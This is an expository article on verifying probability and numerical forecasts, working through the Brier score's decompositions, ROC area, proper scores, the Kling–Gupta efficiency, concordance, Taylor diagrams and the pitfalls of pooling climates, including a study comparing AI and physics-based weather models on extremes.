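*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) includes an example of ten forecasts in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. Suppose three forecasters, D, E and F, each forecast ten such days. The base rate is 0.3, so s_x² is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. D gives a 30% chance of rain every day, and E gives 50% every day. F gives 60% on five days, three of which are wet, and 0% on the other five, which are all dry.

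F's errors are 0.4 on the three wet days, 0.6 on the two dry days with a forecast of 60%, and zero on the rest. The squares add up to 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.2, so F's Brier score is 0.12.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Bias term | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Spread term | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.025 |
| Correlation term | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Correlation with outcomes | undefined | undefined | 0.65 |

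F is the only one who can tell wet days from dry ones to any degree, and the only one with any correlation error.

Brier's figures are twice as large, because the original formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the equal squared error for "no rain". A constant forecast of 30% therefore scores 0.42 in the 1950 paper. The ten real forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale.

### Grouping the days by forecast

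A different decomposition, from *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973), makes D's failure visible. It splits the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. To derive these terms, we group the days by forecast. Group k contains n_k of the n days, f_k is its forecast, and p_k is the share of its days on which it rained.

Within a group the forecast is constant, so its MSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the outcomes:

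MSE of group k = (f_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k).

Averaging over all days, with each group weighted by n_k / n, gives the Brier score. The average of the first part is the reliability term. The second part is the variance within the groups, which equals the total variance minus the variance between the groups:

average of p_k(1 − p_k) = p(1 − p) − average of (p_k − p)².

So

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

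where

reliability = average of (f_k − p_k)²
resolution = average of (p_k − p)²
uncertainty = p(1 − p).

A lower reliability term is better, despite its name. It is zero when the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that it rains on 60% of the days with a forecast of 60%, and so on. Higher resolution is better, because it means that the frequency of rain differed more between days with different forecasts.

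| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| E | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| F | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

D and E each have only one group, whose share of wet days is the base rate, so their resolution is zero. Zero is the worst possible resolution, but it is the best possible value of the correlation term. Murphy's three terms therefore show that D and E did not separate the wet days from the dry ones.

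Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so comparisons between forecasters who faced different events have to account for it. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) gives the example of two doctors who estimate the probability that patients have a disease. One scores 0.13 and the other 0.23, but only 10% of the first doctor's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Subtracting the uncertainty terms of 0.09 and 0.2475 leaves 0.04 for the first doctor and −0.0175 for the second. The first doctor therefore did worse than if they had always forecast the base rate for their patients, while the second did slightly better.

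Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the three terms can also be calculated from the scores of recalibrated forecasts. Recalibration replaces each forecast with the share of wet days in its group. Reliability is the amount by which this lowers the Brier score, and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts' score is than the base-rate forecast's. Recalibrating E turns every 50% into 30% and lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.21, so reliability is 0.04. The recalibrated forecast is the same as the base-rate forecast, so resolution is zero. Weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution.

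### When resolution misleads

Resolution depends on whether forecasts differ, not on how much. If F moved every forecast 99% of the way to 30%, giving 30.3% and 29.7%, resolution would still be 0.09, while the correlation term would fall to about 0.001. Rounding those forecasts to whole percentages would make all ten 30% and reduce resolution to zero.

Resolution can also be far too high. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing gives a different probability on each of ten days. Every group then contains a single day, so p_k is always 0 or 1 and resolution is 0.21, the maximum. The reliability term rises by the same amount, so the Brier score is still correct, but the split is useless. The usual remedy is to put similar probabilities into the same bin. Siegert notes that if forecasts vary within a bin, Murphy's terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

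In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) avoid bins by recalibrating under the rule that a higher forecast can never get a lower recalibrated probability. This rule also addresses another weakness of resolution, which ignores whether events become more or less frequent as the forecast rises. Yates describes a market analyst who gives a 20% chance of a rise to stocks that always rise and 70% to stocks that never do. The analyst's resolution is perfect, and Yates argues that a smart investor would act on the reverse of the forecasts. Under Dimitriadis and colleagues' rule, the recalibrated probabilities would all equal the base rate, so the analyst would get no credit for discrimination.

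With only ten days, F's resolution could be partly luck. If F had chosen the five days for a 60% forecast at random, it would have had a 1 in 12 chance of including all three wet days, and its resolution would have averaged 0.023 instead of zero. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the decomposition, like potential skill, overstates what recalibration could achieve.

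### Why F has too little spread without being too cautious

F is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on exactly 60% of the days when F said 60% and on none of the days when F said 0%. Its forecasts still have a smaller standard deviation than the outcomes, 0.3 compared with 0.458. The resulting spread term of 0.025 is therefore not a sign that F is underconfident.

When forecasts are calibrated, each f_k equals p_k, so the variance of the forecasts is the same as the resolution. With a reliability of zero, the Brier score becomes

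Brier score = s_x² − s_f².

The two spreads can therefore be equal only if the Brier score is zero, which requires forecasts of 100% on every wet day and 0% on every dry day. Any other calibrated forecaster has a positive spread term. Outcomes are always 0 or 1, while honest probabilities usually lie in between.

The shortfall remains even when every probability is known exactly. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, then used those probabilities as the forecasts. The median Brier score was 0.167. In the long run, about 0.045 of this is spread error and 0.122 is correlation error, even though no better probabilities were possible.

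In *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, Vieira (2026) derives the three-term split for the Brier score and concludes that forecasters should match the variability of their forecasts to that of the outcomes, while keeping the correlation as high as possible. Matching is necessary for a score of zero, but it is wrong advice for a forecaster who can't reach zero. Stretching F's forecasts around 30% until their spread matched would give 76% and −16%, and −16% isn't a probability. Forecasts of 96% and 4% would have almost exactly the same spread as the outcomes, but they would raise F's Brier score from 0.12 to 0.186.

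Too much caution in the forecasts increases the reliability term. If F had said 45% and 15%, it would have rained more often than stated on the days with the higher forecast and less often on the others, and the reliability term would have been 0.0225. Brier reported the opposite fault, overconfidence, in a set of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

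### Grouping the days by outcome

Murphy's terms depend on how often it rained after each forecast. One can also group the pairs of forecasts and outcomes by outcome, and look at what the forecaster had said before rainy days and before dry ones. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, treat these as two ways of describing the same pairs. Yates's decomposition of the Brier score uses the second approach.

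Its basic form is the expanded MSE from before anyone completes a square:

Brier score = p(1 − p) + s_f² + b² − 2 × covariance.

With outcomes of 0 and 1, the covariance has a simple meaning. Let f₁ be the mean forecast on wet days and f₀ the mean forecast on dry days. Then

covariance = (f₁ − f₀) × p(1 − p).

For F, f₁ is 0.6 and f₀ is 1.2/7, or 0.171. The difference is 0.429, and multiplying by 0.21 gives a covariance of 0.09.

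Yates also divides the variance of the forecasts. If a forecaster gave one probability on all wet days and another on all dry days, the variance would be (f₁ − f₀)² p(1 − p), the minimum for that difference. Anything above this is excess scatter, which Yates attributes to cues unrelated to the event. F's variance of 0.09 consists of a minimum of 0.039 and an excess of 0.051, so the score is

0.21 + 0.039 + 0.051 + 0 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.12.

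F's excess comes entirely from the dry days, when the forecast was sometimes 60% and sometimes 0%. We would expect two of five well-calibrated 60% forecasts to fall on dry days, so the excess doesn't mean that F followed irrelevant cues.

For a constant forecast, the variance and the covariance are both zero, which leaves the uncertainty and the squared bias. Zero variance helps, because variance adds to the score, but only covariance can bring the score below p(1 − p). Yates wrote that covariance "indexes the heart of forecasting skill", and advised forecasters to keep their variance as low as they could without giving up covariance. Vieira's rearrangement is meant to make the need for this qualification obvious, but for constant forecasts it hides the missing covariance.

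### Forecasting basketball games

Yates asked 38 students and staff at two American universities to forecast 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13 of them, so always giving it a 65% chance would have produced a mean squared error of 0.2275. Only nine people did better, and 15 did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

Two people gave a constant forecast, one of 50% and the other of 60%. The table compares them with three others whose results Yates reports in detail. The three terms are calculated from the published variances, covariances and biases.

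| Forecaster | Brier score | Bias term | Spread term | Correlation term | f₁ − f₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 38 | 0.176 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.087 | 0.280 |
| Always 60% | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.228 | 0 | 0 |
| One place above the median | 0.243 | 0.022 | 0.163 | 0.058 | 0.026 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.228 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst of the 38 | 0.369 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.325 | −0.075 |

The best forecaster had a larger correlation term than the person just above the median, whose forecasts were hardly any higher when the home team won. That person's correlation was only about 0.17, compared with 0.59 for the best forecaster, but their forecasts varied only a third as much, which made the term smaller. The worst forecaster had the smallest spread term. Ranking these five people by either term alone would be badly misleading.

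People also tended to move their forecasts towards 50% when they felt they knew little about the teams. Asking them how much they knew wouldn't have separated the ignorant from the cautious in this study, because the average correlation between people's rated knowledge of a game and their score on it was −0.007. Yates notes that these were amateurs and that trained forecasters might judge their own knowledge better.

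### The ROC curve

Another common measure uses only the order of the probabilities. Suppose a town issues a rain warning whenever the forecast reaches some threshold. The hit rate is the share of wet days with a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of dry days with one. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

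For F, a threshold above 60% produces no warnings, so the curve starts at (0, 0). A threshold of 60% catches all three wet days and gives false alarms on two of the seven dry ones, which gives the point (0.29, 1). A threshold of 0% produces a warning every day, which gives the point (1, 1). The area under the straight lines joining these points is 6/7, or 0.86. A perfect forecaster would have an area of 1.

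The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen wet day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counted as half. F has 21 pairs of one wet day and one dry day. The wet day has the higher forecast in 15 of them, and the other six are ties, so the area is (15 + 3)/21, again 0.86.

With a constant forecast, every pair is a tie, so the ROC area is 0.5. Equivalently, the town either warns every day or never does, so the curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The ROC area is therefore defined even though the correlation is not. But 0.5 is also the expected area for forecasts that vary without any relation to the outcomes, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) explains, so the area alone doesn't distinguish those forecasts from a constant one.

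Calibration has no effect on the area, because only the order of the forecasts counts. F would keep an area of 0.86 with forecasts of 30.3% and 29.7%, or with forecasts of 100% and 99%. The second pair would have a Brier score of 0.69, far worse than E's. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* calls this insensitivity to reliability a deficiency and also asks centres for reliability diagrams, which plot the share of events that occurred against the forecast probability. But it says the ROC curve is often more suitable for seasonal forecasts, because reliability diagrams are sensitive to small samples.

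The Brier score and the ROC curve can rank forecasts differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of next-day probabilities for solar flares. The Korean space weather agency's forecasts discriminated worst on the ROC curve, but their Brier score of 0.184 was better than the 0.193 of Trinity College Dublin's forecasts. The Dublin forecasts better separated days with flares from days without, but their probabilities were too high. The US forecasts were well calibrated, discriminated best and had the lowest Brier score, 0.144.

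### Why honesty still gives the best expected score

None of this changes the Brier score's main attraction, which is that it is proper. A score is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by giving a probability other than the one they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but says f. The expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part doesn't depend on f, and the first is zero only when f = q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by being honest, which makes the score strictly proper. Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system", and noted that someone with no skill does best by giving the climatological probability instead of always predicting the more likely outcome. Always saying 0% on the ten days would have scored 0.30, compared with D's 0.21.

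The same formula shows how hiding information worsens the expected score. If F believed the probabilities of 60% and 0% but said 30% every day, F's expected score would rise from 0.12 to 0.21, even though the correlation term would fall from 0.095 to zero. The increase of 0.09 is the resolution F would have given up. Only the whole score is proper, so a forecaster paid for a low correlation term would do best to give the same probability every day.

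However, the incentive to be exact is weak. Hoessly points out that being wrong by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, because the penalty is squared. F could move both forecasts halfway to 30% and lose only a quarter of the 0.09.

The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. It penalises false certainty much more heavily. The Korean flare forecasts had an infinite average on it, which can happen only if something occurs that a forecaster called impossible. Not every score is proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed in a 60% chance of rain would do best to say 100%. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that Murphy's kind of split extends to every proper score, with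 terms that include reliability and resolution.

Some meteorologists have wanted a score to be equitable as well as proper, meaning that all constant forecasts get the same expected score, on the grounds that none of them shows any skill. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no score that averages separate penalties for each forecast can be both. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, a strictly proper score must give a better expected result to someone who always says 30% than to someone who always says 50%, but an equitable score must give them the same expected result. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important. Yates gives an example that supports this choice. A banker who always gives the same probability that a borrower will default will probably be much closer to the true rate than a layperson who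 does the same, which shows that the banker knows more about the overall rate, even though neither forecast distinguishes between borrowers.

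## How do other measures for numerical forecasts treat a constant forecast?

Few people judge numerical forecasts by MSE alone. Some other common measures are undefined for A, who forecast 3 centimetres of rain for every town. Others give A a score of zero, and one usually ranks A below someone who guesses at random.

### Correlation and its missing values

Pearson correlation has no value for A because its formula divides by the spread of the forecasts, which is zero for A. Rank correlation has the same problem. It replaces each number with its position in order of size, gives tied numbers their average position, and calculates the Pearson correlation of the positions. A's five forecasts all tie, so each has position 3 and the positions have no spread. B's and C's forecasts are already the numbers 1 to 5, so their rank correlations are still 0.8 and −0.3.

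Anomaly correlation subtracts the normal value for the place and time of year from both forecast and outcome, then correlates the differences, called anomalies. A forecaster who always gives the local normal has anomalies of zero, so the correlation is undefined. But someone who forecasts 10 degrees everywhere has an anomaly of −5 where the normal is 15 and +5 where it is 5. These anomalies vary, so the correlation is defined even though the forecast is constant.

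This measure has two versions. Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, explain that weather centres usually also subtract the average anomaly before correlating. Without that step, even a constant anomaly can have a positive correlation. Suppose the normal rainfall is 2 centimetres in all five towns. A's anomalies are then all 1, and the outcomes' anomalies are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The average product is 1 and the root mean squares are 1 and 1.73, so the correlation is 1/1.73 = 0.58. A gets this correlation only because it forecasts more rain than normal overall.

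Undefined correlations also cause trouble in averages. Bonavita and Geer, for example, calculate the anomaly correlation for each forecast map and then average over many dates. Suppose forecaster G has a correlation of 0.8 in four months and 0.2 in another six. Forecaster H copies G in the four good months and gives a constant forecast in the other six.

| Treatment of undefined correlations | G's average | H's average |
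|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Set them to 0 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Keep them as "not a number" | 0.44 | no result |

Which forecaster ranks first depends on how undefined correlations are handled. If G's forecasts are unbiased and have full spread, their skill is −0.6 in the six poor months, so H does better on MSE by forecasting the mean. Setting H's undefined correlations to 0 gives H no credit for this advantage, while leaving them out treats H's four good months as if they represented all ten. Anyone who publishes such an average should state the convention used and the number of undefined values.

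### The Kling–Gupta efficiency

Hydrologists often use the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which appeared earlier as a calibration target:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²],

where β is the mean forecast divided by the mean outcome. Gupta and colleagues treated r, α and β as coordinates in space. A perfect model is at the point where all three equal 1, and the KGE is 1 minus the distance from that point. They proposed it mainly to expose problems with calibrating models on MSE, and did not present it as a generally better measure.

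For A, α is 0 and β is 1, but r has no value. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Technical note*, set r to 0, on the grounds that the ups and downs of the observed flow have no relationship with those of a constant. That gives

KGE = 1 − √(1 + 1 + 0) = 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41.

Many hydrologists had assumed that the mean flow would have a KGE of 0, just as its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is 0. Knoben and colleagues list studies that treated negative KGE values as bad, including a 2018 study of Knoben's own whose figures masked those values. But a model with a KGE of −0.2 is better than the mean flow by this measure.

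The KGE of −0.41 depends on the convention for r. Setting r to 1 would give 0, and setting it to −1 would give −1.24. The KGE therefore jumps when forecasts become exactly constant. When the forecasts are shrunk to 1% of their original spread, B's have a KGE of −0.01 and C's have −0.63. Rounding these forecasts to whole centimetres makes them constant, so both forecasters get −0.41, although their MSEs hardly change.

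The mean is also easy to beat on this measure. When the forecasts have the right mean and spread, the KGE equals r, so it is 0.8 for B and −0.3 for C. C therefore beats A, even though its MSE is 5.2 and A's is 2. Of the 120 orderings of the numbers 1 to 5, 93 have a higher KGE than A, but only 21 have a lower MSE. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual towns would usually get a better KGE by guessing at random than by forecasting the mean.

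Knoben and colleagues point out that the KGE has no built-in benchmark. They recommend that modellers choose one explicitly, and they describe a skill score for comparing a model with it:

KGE skill = (KGE of the model − KGE of the benchmark) / (1 − KGE of the benchmark).

With the mean as the benchmark, B's KGE skill is 0.86 and C's is 0.08. A forecast can have positive KGE skill without beating the mean on MSE.

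The KGE also measures bias differently. Knoben and colleagues added a constant to the observed flows of three rivers, which leaves r and α at 1.

| Spread of flow / mean flow | Added bias, as a share of mean flow | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2.06 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency measures bias relative to the spread of the outcomes, and the KGE measures it relative to their mean. The KGE is therefore a poor choice for quantities whose mean can be close to zero, such as winter temperatures in Celsius.

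### Concordance correlation

Lin proposed the concordance correlation in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) to measure how closely two sets of readings agree. On a plot of one set against the other, perfect agreement puts every point on the 45-degree line through the origin. NCSS's *Lin’s Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, a page from a statistics program's manual, gives the formula, which in the present notation is

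concordance = 2 × covariance / (b² + s_f² + s_x²).

For a constant forecast, the covariance is 0, but the denominator is positive as long as the outcomes vary. A's concordance is therefore 0, and no convention is needed to define it.

The same formula can be written as

concordance = 1 − MSE / (b² + s_f² + s_x²).

The denominator is the MSE that the forecasts would have if their covariance with the outcomes were zero, so concordance is the proportion of that error that the covariance removes. Concordance is 0.8 for B and −0.3 for C. If B adds 10 to every forecast, B's concordance falls to 0.03, though the Pearson correlation is unchanged.

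*lcc*, a paper on a software package for computing concordance, defines it as r times an accuracy factor between 0 and 1, and interprets zero as no agreement. But forecasts with very different errors can have a concordance of zero. Both A, with an MSE of 2, and someone who forecasts 30 centimetres for every town, with an MSE of 731, get zero. Forecasts that vary but have no linear relation to the rain also get zero.

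Unlike the KGE, concordance has no jump. B's squeezed forecasts have a concordance of 0.016, close to A's, so concordance barely reflects the information that recalibration could recover from them. For a given positive correlation, both concordance and the KGE are highest at a spread ratio of 1, whereas MSE is lowest at a spread ratio of r.

### The Taylor diagram

Climate modellers often plot spread, correlation and error together. *Summarizing multiple aspects of model performance in a single diagram* (Taylor, 2001) shows how one point can represent all three. The point's distance from the origin is s_f, and the cosine of its angle from the horizontal axis is r. The point for the outcomes lies on the horizontal axis, s_x from the origin.

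The two points and the origin form the same triangle as the forecast and outcome arrows described earlier. The squared distance between the points is s_f² + s_x² − 2 r s_f s_x by the law of cosines, which is the MSE without the bias term.

Taylor used the diagram to compare the yearly cycle of rainfall over India in 28 climate models. Three of the models had similarly high correlations with the observations, but the seasonal swing was much too small in one and far too large in another. A fourth model had a reasonable swing but a poor correlation, because its monsoon came too early. These faults are much easier to see on the diagram than in 28 overlapping curves.

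A constant forecast lies at the origin. Its distance from the outcomes' point is s_x, so the diagram correctly shows A's error as √2, or about 1.41, centimetres. But its angle is undefined, because lines in every direction pass through the origin. B's and C's squeezed forecasts lie so close to the origin that their dots would be hard to tell from A's. The diagram also leaves out bias, so constant forecasts of 3 and 30 centimetres appear at the same point.

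Forecasts with the best spread for their correlation, s_f = r s_x, lie on a semicircle whose diameter runs from the origin to the outcomes' point. As r falls to zero, a forecast's point moves along the semicircle to the origin. Bonavita and Geer found that the European weather centre's ensemble average follows this path almost exactly in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. They expect it to continue to the origin at longer ranges, where the forecast no longer differs from the normal and contains no information.

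They also adapt a measure called forecast information, which Feng, Toth, Zhang and Peña introduced in 2024. In Bonavita and Geer's version, it equals r s_f / s_x, or rα. It is zero for a constant forecast, because it is the covariance divided by the variance of the outcomes. The pattern error then splits into two squares:

(s_x − r s_f)² + (1 − r²) s_f².

Bonavita and Geer call the square root of the first part the information error and the square root of the second part the noise error. For A, the first part is 2 and the second is 0. For B, they are 0.08 and 0.72.

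In Bonavita and Geer's 10-day forecasts, the ensemble average had an anomaly correlation above 0.7, compared with about 0.6 for a single unperturbed forecast. The average still had 12% less information because it varied less. Bonavita and Geer conclude that the single forecast has more fundamental skill. They define this as the ability to distinguish between outcomes, which later statistical correction can't improve. But simple rescaling changes forecast information. B could reduce the information error to zero by multiplying each forecast's distance from 3 by 1.25, without learning anything about the towns. The measure is useful for detecting forecasts that are too smooth, but it can't show whether the cause is caution or lack of knowledge.

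### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The division of the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty has a counterpart for numerical forecasts. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, develop a general version that also covers forecasts of medians and other quantities. For forecasts of the mean, it requires three MSEs: that of the original forecasts, that of the recalibrated forecasts, and that of the climatology forecast. Then

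miscalibration = MSE of the original − MSE of the recalibrated
discrimination = MSE of climatology − MSE of the recalibrated
uncertainty = MSE of climatology.

It follows that

MSE = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

If recalibration uses a straight line, miscalibration is the sum of the bias term and Murphy's conditional bias term, and discrimination is r² s_x². Dividing this discrimination by uncertainty gives the potential skill.

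Gneiting and Resin instead use isotonic regression, which applies the rule already described for probabilities, that a higher forecast never gets a lower recalibrated value. The calculation starts with the outcomes listed in order of their forecasts, which for B gives 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, both are replaced with their average, and this is repeated until no value is lower than the one before it. B's recalibrated forecasts become 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5, with an MSE of 0.2. C's list is 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. Averaging 5 with 1 gives 3 and 3, and so does averaging 4 with 2, so all five recalibrated values are 3.

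| Forecasts | MSE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| B squeezed to 1% | 1.97 | 1.77 | 1.8 | 2 |
| C | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 2 |

A's forecasts, their recalibrated version and climatology are identical, so the first two terms are zero. The decomposition correctly shows that A is calibrated but unable to separate the towns. B's squeezed forecasts get full credit for their order, and their lack of spread counts as miscalibration.

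With few cases, isotonic regression fits chance patterns. For random orderings of the numbers 1 to 5, discrimination averages 0.64, almost a third of its maximum. Someone guessing at random therefore tends to score higher on discrimination than A, and B's 1.8 is probably too high as well.

### Forecasting record heat, cold and wind

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, used this decomposition to investigate why studies disagreed about whether AI weather models, which learn from past weather data, forecast extremes better or worse than physics-based models. They compared three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, with the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based model, using forecasts for 1 to 10 days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. They counted an event as extreme if it broke the local 1979–2017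 record for that month. The main results cover all land outside Antarctica.

One score they tested was the MSE in only those cases where an extreme occurred, which favours constant forecasts of extremes. Suppose more than 3.5 centimetres of rain counts as extreme in the five towns, so that only the last two qualify. A forecast of 4.5 centimetres for every town has an MSE of 0.25 in those two, compared with 0.5 for B and 2.5 for A. The three false alarms in the drier towns don't count. The physics-based model generally did best on this measure for heat, cold and wind.

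They also used a threshold-weighted MSE that includes false alarms. Its penalty for each case is:

- the ordinary squared error, if forecast and outcome both exceed the threshold;
- the square of the outcome's excess over the threshold, if only the outcome exceeds it;
- e² + 2ed, if only the forecast exceeds it, where e is the forecast's excess and d is the outcome's distance below the threshold;
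- zero, if neither exceeds it.

Averaged over the five towns, this gives 0.2 for B, 0.5 for A and 2.5 for the constant forecast of 4.5. B forecast 4 for the town that got 3 centimetres and 3 for the town that got 4. These errors are the same size and cross the threshold in opposite directions, but the false alarm is penalised 0.75 and the miss only 0.25. Biegert and colleagues note this three-to-one ratio and warn that it doesn't reflect the real harm from misses and false alarms.

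On the threshold-weighted score, the physics-based model did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges, and Aurora generally did best. The results for heat records explain much of the reversal:

| Model | Records missed | False alarms, as a share of forecast records | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
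| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics-based model caught more records but often forecast ones that didn't happen. The AI models forecast too few.

The decomposition showed that discrimination was similar in all four models, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, which rose sharply with forecast range in the physics-based model. The models therefore contained roughly the same information about extremes, and the earlier studies disagreed largely because their scores penalised different kinds of miscalibration.

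This doesn't show that the physics-based model is faulty, because calibration here means that forecasts match the average outcome, whereas a single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold-weighted score arguably favours AI models trained on squared error. They give no margins of error for the miscalibration and discrimination terms, and the test covers only one year.

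The threshold-weighted version can fail to distinguish varying forecasts from a constant one. All forecasts below the threshold get the same score, and if the recalibrated forecasts also stay below it, discrimination is zero. A forecaster who can tell a cool day from a hot one, but never has enough evidence to expect a record, then gets the same result as someone who forecasts the mean every day.

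### Pooling different climates

Biegert and colleagues calculated the decomposition separately at each grid point and then averaged the results. Pooling cases from different places or seasons can make forecasters look skilful when they know nothing beyond the local climate.

Suppose winter and summer have equal numbers of days, with mean temperatures of 0 and 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 5 degrees within each season. A forecaster predicts 0 degrees every day in winter and 20 every day in summer. Within each season the forecast is constant, so its correlation is undefined and its skill against the seasonal mean is 0.

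Now pool the two seasons. The overall mean is 10, and each seasonal mean is 10 degrees away from it. The variance of the outcomes is therefore 5² + 10² = 125, which makes s_x about 11.2. The forecasts have a spread of 10, and their covariance with the outcomes is 100. That gives

r = 100 / (10 × 11.2) = 0.89
skill = 1 − 25/125 = 0.8.

The pooled figures correctly reflect the forecaster's knowledge that summer is warmer than winter, but they don't measure whether the forecaster can tell a warm July day from a cool one. Anomaly correlation avoids this problem if the normals are seasonal, because the forecast anomalies are then all zero.

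Pooling also hides differences between forecasters. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.6 within each season, and the spread that minimizes MSE at that correlation, has an MSE of 16 and a skill of 0.36 against the seasonal mean. Their pooled skill is 0.87, only slightly above the 0.80 for forecasting the seasonal mean every time.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated the effect on an imaginary planet with two small islands, one warmer than the other. Nobody can predict the weather on either island, so the forecasts are random draws from each island's own climate. When they pooled 40,000 simulated days from each island, three common scores for forecasting temperatures above zero showed positive skill, which grew as the islands' climates moved further apart. At the extreme, the warm island is almost always above zero and the cold one almost never, so even random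 draws are nearly always right.

They found a similar effect in real rainfall forecasts for the United States, covering January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the equitable threat score:

(hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits).

This score is 0 for someone who always forecasts the event or never does. For more than 5 millimetres of rain in a day, the pooled score was about 0.415. Grouping locations into six categories by how often such rain occurs, scoring each category separately and averaging the results lowered it to about 0.28.

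Hamill and Juras recommend grouping places with similar climates and scoring each group separately, or defining the event relative to the local climate, such as a temperature above the local median. Each group needs enough data to give a reliable score. They also suggest checking, before comparing forecasts, that a climatology forecast gets the score that is supposed to mean no skill. This simple check would catch many such mistakes.

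Pooling can also give some groups much more weight than others. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, show exactly how the skill in each group contributes to the total:

overall skill = sum over groups of (share of cases × skill in the group × reference weight).

The reference weight is the reference forecast's average error in that group divided by its average error overall, so groups where the reference forecast has larger errors count for more. In one of their invented examples, two groups have equal numbers of cases, and the reference forecast's error is 0.26 in one and 2.70 in the other. Halving the forecast's error in the easier group raises overall skill from 0.09 to 0.13, while halving it in the harder group raises overall skill to 0.51.

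Richling and colleagues applied this to German forecasts of temperatures two to five years ahead, using a score for probabilities of three temperature categories. They grouped the forecasts by whether the North Atlantic was in a warm, neutral or cool phase of its slow natural cycle. In one region west of Europe, a newer, finer model had a skill of −0.55 relative to an older one in the warm phase and −0.2 in the cool phase. Both phases lowered overall skill by similar amounts, because the older model's errors were small in the warm phase, making the reference weight only 0.5, compared with 0.9 in the cool phase. A gain in the neutral phase offset these losses.

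This decomposition doesn't correct for a poor choice of reference. With the pooled mean of 10 degrees as the reference, the seasonal forecaster has a skill of 0.8 in both winter and summer, and both reference weights are 1. The skill falls to 0 only when the reference is changed to the seasonal mean.

The table compares the measures for the five-town forecasts and for the seasonal forecaster with both seasons pooled. The pooled rank correlation assumes that temperatures within each season follow a normal distribution. The anomaly correlation uses one climatological average for all five towns, but a separate average for each season in the seasonal example.

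| Measure | A (constant at the mean) | B | C | Seasonal means, pooled | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | undefined | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.89 | Bias and wrong spread |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.86 | Bias, and the size of any difference |
| Anomaly correlation, centred | undefined | 0.8 | −0.3 | undefined | Bias and wrong spread |
| KGE, with undefined r set to 0 | −0.41 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.85 | That the mean has a lower MSE than most random guesses |
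| Concordance correlation | 0 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.89 | The difference between a good constant and a bad one |
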